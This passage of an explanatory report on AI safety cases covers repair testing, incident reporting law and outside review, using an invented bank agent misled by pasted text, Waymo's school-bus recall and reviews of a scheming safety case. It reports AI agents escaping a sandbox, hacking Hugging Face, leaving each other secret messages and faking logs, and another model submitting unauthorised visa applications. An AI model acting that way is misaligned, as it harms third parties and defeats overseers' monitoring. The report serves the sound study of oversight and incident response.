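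IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a process in which several senior managers, such as the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also tempt them to classify an incident as less serious than it was.

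These guidelines apply only to reinforcement-learning training, so they do not cover whether a released product may keep running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers deployment as well as training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. A deployed model needs wider access, so the company relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

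That change matters for an operator's safety case because a record of good behaviour inside a sealed sandbox, where the model had few chances to do harm, is weak evidence of how it will behave with access to customers' files. OpenAI says that it assesses at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient, and that an internal advisory group may review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

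### Judging one's own authorisation

In all these cases, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. There are good arguments for leaving such decisions to the developer. Its engineers know the system best and can stop it within minutes, which no outside body could do. OpenAI's pauses also set back its research considerably, so commercial pressure evidently does not always keep a developer from stopping.

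California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the opposite view in a lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the July restart gives them some support. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work.

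Anthropic's record also gives reason for doubt. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic pledged to pause in similar circumstances, then withdrew the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals continue. That may be true, but a company could use the same argument to justify continuing after almost any incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic reported two alignment problems in its models.

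OpenAI wants common standards, partly because of this pressure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says the company complains of having to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI proposes that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, but leaves open who would enforce this. The company prefers a capability measure based on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify its published scores because they come from internal code.

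An outside authority would not necessarily decide better. The FAA did not depend on sales of the 737 MAX, and its own staff had produced an alarming projection, yet it accepted an untested assumption about pilots. An independent authority helps only if it demands evidence for the most important assumptions.

The case for outside judgement is much stronger for restarting a system than for stopping it. Speed matters when stopping, and a developer that stops too readily mostly harms itself and its customers. Before a restart, there is time for someone else to examine the evidence, and restarting is the decision OpenAI got wrong in July. The invented bank could divide the two decisions internally by letting the head of the agent's product team, whose bonus depends on how many customers use the agent, suspend it at any time but not vote on when it returns.

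## Repairing the system and testing the repair

While the invented bank blocks account changes in sessions with pasted text, its engineers add the labels that cut wrong changes from 20 to 3 in 1,000 reruns of the plumber's session. They could easily remove the last 3 by adding a rule about account numbers in plumbers' invoices to the agent's instructions. A thousand reruns without a wrong change would then show that the agent handles that invoice correctly. They would be almost no evidence of how it handles a pasted email from a landlord, because a rule that covers only plumbers' invoices would pass the same test as a general repair.

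A repair can also fix its target completely and leave much of the harm in place, because the same harm may have several causes.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In December 2025 the self-driving taxi company Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. The repaired software gives priority to staying stopped for the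 bus.

Engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls "successful validation", which it does not describe. It linked no collisions and 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from before the rollout was complete.

The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all its buses, recorded its 20th violation of the school year on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of Austin's first 20 violations had either a different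 cause or one that Waymo had not established.

The January violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The repaired software may have worked as intended, because the car waited until a person gave it wrong information. The car would have passed a test that reproduced only the original fault.

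In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. A district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that "another two or three violations" followed. The tests had little chance of reproducing the failure because it was so rare. Waymo's cars met thousands of school buses a week, according to a company statement quoted by Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, and few of those encounters led to a citation. Waymo also described the session as data collection, and any recordings it used to improve the software could no longer be used as unseen test data.

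Waymo and the district never agreed on what would count as success. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, and asked Waymo to keep them off the road at the start and end of the school day until it could give one. Waymo refused. One violation after the update was enough to show that the repair had failed by the district's standard, though a few might be acceptable by Waymo's. But nobody could check Waymo's claim without knowing how often its cars and human drivers met a stopped bus. Austin's police noted that about 98% of drivers who got a ticket for passing a bus did not get a second one that term. That comparison is rather unfair to Waymo, because the same software drives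 the whole fleet and so meets far more buses than any one person.

NHTSA had been investigating since October 2025. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and was still open in early December. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

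The regulator's finding is strong evidence that the update did not end the problem, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next 12. Most would have come after the repair, yet the monthly average would have fallen from 20 to five. The real total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

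Waymo's statement about citations is also limited evidence. Waymo found the first known case of the fault through its own monitoring, and that case never led to a citation, so citations undercount violations. Schools were also closed for part of the period since March.

Ordinary car software has similar problems. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a query into a Ford update meant to stop rear-view cameras from freezing, after five owners complained of frozen images in vehicles that already had the update.

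### Turning one incident into many tests

The invented bank's engineers start by listing what could vary in the plumber's session. The pasted text could come from an invoice, an email, a web page or a relative's message. The misleading line could be about an account number, an address or a transfer limit. Its author could phrase it as a suggestion, an order or something already agreed, and could put it at the beginning, middle or end of the text. Together, these options give 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 variants.

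The engineers run each variant 100 times and look at each variant's failure rate separately. If the agent failed a quarter of the time on one variant and never on the other 107, its average failure rate would be about 2 in 1,000. That would be lower than the 3 in 1,000 from the plumber's session, but a criminal who found the weak variant could use it on every customer.

The engineers also write variants in which the misleading line is in a payment reference. Labels on pasted text can't help with these, so the agent should keep failing them until the engineers label references too. If it passes before then, the test is probably too easy.

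### Keeping some tests unseen

The repair team works with most of the variants, and a colleague outside the team keeps the rest hidden. The colleague holds back whole groups, such as every message from a relative, because with a random split nearly every hidden variant would closely resemble one the team had seen, such as the same email with the line moved from the middle to the end. The colleague also adds variants that nobody on the team has thought of. If the repaired agent makes 1 mistake per 1,000 sessions on the familiar variants and 9 on the hidden ones, the team has probably fitted its repair to the examples it had. The safety case should use the error rate on the hidden variants.

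A hidden test becomes less reliable the more often the team uses it. Suppose the team tries ten versions of the repair, each of which still fails 1% of the time, on a hidden test of 200 sessions. Each version has a 13% chance of passing all 200 sessions, but there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten will. The team would then choose that version and wrongly believe it was better than the others. The colleague can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and writing new variants for the final test.

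Training a model on a test case can immediately make that case useless as evidence of a repair. If the bank sends the plumber's session to its supplier, and the supplier trains the model on it, the model may learn only the right response to that invoice. It would then pass the test even if the underlying fault remained. The same is true if the engineers add the session to the agent's instructions as an example.

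An incident used in training can still serve as a regression test, because a failure would still show that the old fault has returned. The bank should record when the incident went into training and write a new variant to replace it as evidence. It should also keep hidden variants out of support requests and any service whose terms allow the supplier to train on what customers send.

Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack against its new safeguards, monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack, so its engineers presumably knew what the system had to catch. Recorded agents also can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor, as live ones might, and an alert in a replay doesn't show that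 anyone would have acted on it in time. Monitoring also caught the escape on 20 September, which is better evidence because nobody had chosen the event beforehand, though it is only one event.

### Faults that the repair introduces

A customer of the invented bank might paste in a new landlord's details and type "please add her". The agent may now refuse, because the account number is in text labelled as someone else's. If the engineers counted only wrong changes, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score, so they also require at least 95% of legitimate requests with pasted text to still succeed.

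Waymo's repair needed a similar check. Its cars had driven on because the company wanted them to keep out of the way of buses, so testers needed to confirm that the repaired cars still kept out of the way where it was safe and legal.

Attackers can also imitate the labels. A criminal could write an invoice with a fake marker for the end of the pasted text, so that the next line seems to come from the customer. The engineers add forged markers to the tests and make the chat software remove them before the model reads the message. They also rerun the tests behind other claims that the labels might affect, such as the claim about customers' balances.

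### How many clean sessions would restore the claim

The invented bank plans a button that copies an invoice or email into the chat, and expects pasted text to grow from 1% to 10% of sessions. Its top claim allows 1 unauthorised change in 100,000 sessions. The engineers let sessions with pasted text use up half of that rate. They had considered giving them three-quarters, but want to leave room for payment references and for causes they have not found. If a tenth of all sessions may produce 0.5 unauthorised changes per 100,000 sessions overall, the limit within that tenth is

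0.5 in 100,000 ÷ 0.10 = 5 in 100,000

By the 3/n rule, the bank needs 3 ÷ 0.00005 = 60,000 sessions with pasted text and no unauthorised changes to support this limit with 95% confidence. If half of unauthorised changes go undetected, the rate of detected changes has to be below 2.5 in 100,000, so the bank needs 120,000 sessions with pasted text and no detected changes.

Labels alone would probably fail this test. In the first month, the agent made 30 unauthorised changes per 100,000 sessions with pasted text. If labels reduce mistakes everywhere as much as they did in the plumber's session, the rate will fall to 4.5 per 100,000, which is just inside the limit. But at that rate, 60,000 sessions would contain 2.7 unauthorised changes on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 7%. To have an 80% chance of passing, the repaired agent would need a rate of about 0.4 per 100,000.

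The engineers therefore add another safeguard. To confirm a payee change in a session with pasted text, the customer must type the last four digits of the new account number, which is harder to do out of habit than tapping a button.

Before the test begins, the bank writes down the result that would restore the claim, which is no known unauthorised changes in 120,000 sessions with pasted text. Extending the test after a bad result would make it easier to pass. If the bank detects every unauthorised change and the true rate is exactly at the limit, a test that requires 60,000 clean sessions would wrongly pass the agent 5% of the time. Supporting the same limit with one unauthorised change would take about 95,000 sessions. If the bank extends the test to that number only after seeing the change, the chance of wrongly passing the agent rises to about 8%. The plan can allow an extension only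 if it sets stricter requirements to compensate.

The plan also requires the count to restart from zero if anyone changes the labels, the model or the confirmation screen during the test.

If the repaired system passed the test, the top claim would be restored through a new argument. The old sub-claim that customers stop 99% of wrong changes would still be false, so the safety case would rely on separate rates for sessions with and without pasted text. The 90% of sessions without pasted text could have up to 5.6 unauthorised changes per million and the top claim would still hold. Their upper bound from the first month was 1.5 per million, or 3 if the bank missed half of the unauthorised changes.

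### Returning to service in stages

The bank needs real sessions for this test, because simulated customers can't show whether people will type four digits without thinking. But if the repair did nothing, 120,000 sessions would produce 36 unauthorised changes, so the bank begins with a small share of its customers.

| Stage at the invented bank | Sessions with pasted text | Extra protection | Result needed to go on |
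|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with hidden variants | 20,000 | No real accounts | At most 3 wrong changes proposed per 1,000 sessions with a misleading line; at least 95% of legitimate requests succeed |
| 5% of customers, for a month | 10,000 | Staff phone the customer before a confirmed change takes effect | No customer has confirmed an unwanted change |
| All customers | 120,000 | 24-hour delay on first payments to new payees | No known unauthorised changes |

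The month with 5% of customers is just long enough to detect a repair that has no effect. At the old rate, customers would confirm three unwanted changes on average that month, and the chance of none would be 5%. A mediocre repair could easily pass this stage, since an agent at three times the limit would have a 22% chance of a month with no confirmed unwanted changes. The last stage includes all customers and takes about 18 days. If a customer confirms an unwanted change during either live stage, the bank restores the block the same day.

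The bank chooses the 5% at random rather than asking for volunteers, and records which version each customer has. Without such records, a staged release can cause confusion, as it did in Austin. On 20 November, the district's lawyer wrote to Waymo that five violations had occurred since the company's 5 November letter about its update, and concluded that the update was not working as intended. But Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may have been running the old software.

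### When the model changes

When the supplier replaces the language model, the bank can reuse its tests, but it has to run the familiar and hidden variants again before it switches. Evidence that the account software can block a change still holds, because the model plays no part in the block. Evidence about customers is harder to judge because, although they are the same people, a new model might explain its mistaken changes more convincingly. The bank should therefore check a sample of confirmations again.

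A component can become unsafe even if nobody has changed it. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, its cars already had the features for getting out of the way of buses, but the dangerous behaviour appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Even if earlier tests of those features were accurate for the old software, they were no longer evidence about the cars on the road.

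The bank can prepare for this by writing an expiry condition next to each piece of evidence, such as "any change to the model or the labels". It removes expired results from the argument but archives them so that investigators can see what the authorisation once relied on. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of checked safety cases, which would let oversight bodies follow such changes across versions.

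An expiry condition doesn't help if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. To catch such changes, the bank can rerun the plumber's session every week without labels. If mistakes jump from about 20 in 1,000 to 60 in 1,000, or fall to zero, something has probably changed, and the bank should ask the supplier what it was.

### What organisations do after an incident

There is little evidence on which responses to AI incidents work. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and used a language model to extract what people had done in response. They found responses in 6,893 articles and sorted them into 32 types. They took 23 of the types from a list that other researchers had drawn from published frameworks, and added nine.

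The added types account for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels that the language model assigned, or 40%. They include withdrawing a feature, limiting where people may use a system, suing, fining, paying compensation, investigating the cause and denying responsibility. Published frameworks therefore seem to leave out much of what happens after an incident. But the labels count responses in articles, so a widely reported incident counts many times. They also cover the actions of courts and regulators as well as companies, and the researchers checked only samples of them by hand. News articles are probably more likely to report apologies and shutdowns than software tests, which companies seldom announce.

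Despite the paper's title, its method cannot show whether a response worked, because it records only what each article reported at the time. One of its examples is an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. The responses the model extracted include an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and stricter enforcement of YouTube's rules, but the app was still showing disturbing videos, according to the article's headline.

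## Reporting to authorities and independent review

When Waymo recalled its software, American law required it to file a public report on the fault and the repair, which outsiders could compare with how its cars drove afterwards. AI developers have weaker duties. Most of the rules require them to report only after severe harm, and few require them to review their safety case.

### What the main AI regimes require

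| Regime | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Near misses | Must the safety justification change after an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | The provider must reassess the risk |
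| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models, if they signed | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Not reportable, but can require a revision | Yes, if the incident materially undermines it |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four types of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only some cases of deception by a model | No |
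| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same as in California | 72 hours | As in California | No |
| White House task force | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Not specified | Not specified, but companies must put things right |

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 9 requires providers to use this data when they reassess a system's risks, even if the system has not hurt anyone.

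Under Article 73, as Sidhu and colleagues set out, the provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. It must then investigate and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities.

Providers expected these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect before those dates. An agent like the invented bank's would probably be exempt even then, because changing a payee is not on the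 list, though banking or data protection law might still require a report.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful ones have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved an incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

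Signatories must also write a model report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable, so it serves much the same purpose as a safety case. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the model "or a similar model", so one company's near miss could oblige a competitor to revise its report. No other regime in the table goes as far, although the developer still judges whether an event is serious enough to require an update.

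California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its four types of critical safety incident are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
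- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before any harm occurs. The law requires large developers to review their published safety framework every year and to choose their own criteria for updating it sooner, but those criteria don't have to include incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version defined incidents by thresholds for critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final version adopts California's definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

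The federal demands are newer and much vaguer. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website, one in May and 19 in August. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just set up, responded with a statement that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately. *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a news report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, says the task force called notification a critical national security duty. But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

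*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. For now, a company that ignored a demand to report would risk angering the administration, but it is hard to see which law it would break.

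Most of the fixed deadlines run from the moment the developer learns of an incident, so they don't address slow detection. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, but would still have comfortably met a 15-day deadline. Article 72 could do more to reduce such delays because it requires providers to look for problems.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

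California's emergency services office receives reports under SB 53. One of its deputy directors told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three types of incident. Deception is harder to rule out. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The evidence would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.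 The official spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation in late August, and he might have found the question harder to answer with their evidence.

San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers had weakened the hacking provision in California's law so that companies need to report hacking only when it causes physical harm. New York's bill at the time required reports even if serious harm was only possible, which might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. New York has since adopted California's definition, so a similar attack in 2027 would probably not be reportable there either.

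OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The EU rules mainly concern models on the market, and one of the two models in the test was unreleased, so it is unclear how much of the incident OpenAI had to report. GovAI also criticises the EU regime for requiring neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

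The public learned about this incident and others like it mainly from the companies involved, the organisations they had breached, and outside researchers. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If no known incident meets the threshold, the state has little opportunity to find out.

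### Self-driving cars and health software

Some older industries connect events in service much more closely to the safety argument. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents, correct weaknesses and update the vehicles. They must also report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. The regulation's examples of these include "potential safety-relevant gaps" as well as collisions, so a manufacturer may have to report a problem before it causes a crash.

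In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general. It requires manufacturers to have a safety case before a system is approved and to monitor the system in service. Under UN guidelines, this monitoring has three purposes: to check whether the original safety assessment holds in real traffic, to add newly discovered situations to the scenarios that future systems must pass, and to produce safety recommendations for the whole industry. A shared set of scenarios would also help AI developers, because each now builds its tests mostly from its own failures.

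England's National Health Service has two standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for hospitals and other organisations that use the software. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing risk. After release, the manufacturer must collect reports of incidents and safety concerns and assess whether they affect the safety case. If they undermine it, the manufacturer must take corrective action and document it.

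Suppose a prescribing system calculates children's doses from their weight, and its manufacturer assumes that every hospital records weight in kilograms. One hospital imports old records in pounds, and a pharmacist spots a dose more than twice the correct one. The hospital has to revise its safety case because its way of importing records created a hazard, and the manufacturer has to revise its own because other hospitals may import records the same way. Requiring a safety case from both organisations makes it more likely that one of them will notice the false assumption.

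| | Automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157 | Health software in England, DCB0129 and DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and the organisation using the software |
| Outside authority | Approves the vehicle and receives reports of critical incidents | None has to approve the safety case |
| Events without harm | Include potential safety-relevant gaps | Include reported safety concerns |
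| What must follow | Correct the weakness and update vehicles | Reassess the safety case and correct what undermines it |

The English standards are stronger than the UN rules on revision but weaker on enforcement. A hospital can decide, without a regulator's agreement, that its safety case is still valid after an incident. Under the UN rules, an authority that approved a vehicle can question the manufacturer's judgement.

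Either approach would probably have revealed the problem at OpenAI earlier. A carmaker would struggle to deny that a failure like the unauthorised internet access in May was a safety-relevant gap. Under rules like the English ones, OpenAI would have had to ask whether the failure undermined its argument that the tests were isolated. The staff who restarted the tests in July might then have known about the failure.

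### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a GovAI brief published on 18 September 2026, Zaheed Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change matters as much as the first, because most of the known cases of 2026 happened before release.

The next three recommendations would make incidents easier to investigate. Governments should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible, and specify which data developers must preserve. With better tracing, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it.

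The sixth recommendation is to pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. The last is to require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they carry out the plan, and share the lessons across the industry. This recommendation is the most relevant to safety cases, but a company could fix the fault that caused an incident without revisiting the claims in its safety case that the incident disproved. The recommendation would be stronger if the plan also had to list those claims.

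Even with these changes, a reporting regime for frontier developers would miss many AI agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never see the incidents the model causes. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain.

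### The case against broad duties

The practical objection is that authorities could receive too many reports. If only one in 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in September contained something that counted as a near miss, that one company would file about 48,000 reports, and an agency with a small staff could easily overlook the few that mattered.

Regulators have good reason not to ask for a full report on every near miss. Developers could report the most serious ones within days and list the others in a quarterly table, along with the number of tasks their agents attempted. Most public records lack such exposure figures. Regulators would still need a common definition of a near miss, since otherwise the company that recorded them most carefully would seem to have the most dangerous models.

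Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information helps other developers prevent further incidents, but it also helps anyone who wants to sue the company.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how this can happen. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta used the figure against the company when he announced the suit. But his office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, so the company may not have volunteered the number.

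The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the court might count violations very differently, and the state also seeks a share of OpenAI's profits and orders to change its practices. Disclosing little doesn't protect a company either. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that the company did not give enough detail about dozens of the other incidents. OpenAI replied in a statement to CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

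A safe harbour could forbid the state from using a report as evidence while still letting it investigate the same events by other means. Aviation's confidential reporting scheme offers similar protections, except for accidents and crimes. Such exceptions would be hard to write for AI, because an agent's intrusion into another company's computers might be a crime if a person did it. Companies would have little reason to report the incidents that matter most if the protection excluded such cases, but victims might reasonably object if it covered them.

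Broad reporting also creates a security risk. An exact account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help criminals attack a similar one, and a government database of such accounts would be an attractive target. Security researchers handle software flaws by telling the company first and publishing after the repair. AI developers could likewise delay publishing some technical details until the flaw is fixed, but the authority needs those details immediately.

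Cost matters most to small companies. SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that lawmakers raised from $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Independent investigations are expensive even for large developers. If each investigation took one person four months, 80 incidents would take that person nearly 27 years. GovAI's restriction to sufficiently serious events is therefore essential, though someone other than the developer should decide which events qualify.

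### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, which is roughly four months of one person's time. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little involvement.

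DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, so DeepMind concludes that it cannot cause such harm.

The reviewers used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. Each first read the case alone, to form an impression before hearing the group's opinions. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they argued in three counter-cases that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the company running it.

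The reviewers found problems with the scope of DeepMind's safety case before they reached the evidence. DeepMind did not define severe harm or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

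The reviewers also challenged the claim that a model would need great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both failures caused this damage without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. The CrowdStrike damage may have exceeded $2 billion in Britain alone, but Knight Capital's loss was below the threshold, which makes it the weaker example.

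The reviewers thought two of DeepMind's five stealth tests meaningfully supported its claim and two were weak evidence against it. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked high-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack it once deployed. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was doing its best on the tests.

Some of the criticism reflects the reviewers' choice of method. They list many departures from their preferred format for claims, arguments and evidence, but a case can break those conventions and still be correct. They also applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. Comparing how likely each result would be if a claim were true or false made them examine the evidence more closely, but they found the outputs of little direct use.

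Their advice on operational data is more widely useful. They want a developer to state how long its safety case should remain valid and what would invalidate it, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. The developer should also monitor for events that undermine the case. These steps matter especially for DeepMind's argument, because the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the company is trying to improve. Reviewers should receive representative logs, monitor output, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the promised controls were running.

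The review appeared in April 2026, by which time Google had released newer models. Closer cooperation might have made the review faster. The reviewers say they could have rejected the case early over its scope and asked for the missing information, instead of spending time reconstructing it themselves.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Outside reviewers often depend on the developer for both access and permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to an 18-day period from 26 June to 13 July, although staff had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded,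 which were the most important questions for a revised safety case.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as Anthropic had already promised. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers. The blogger thezvi quotes more of the terms.

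| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
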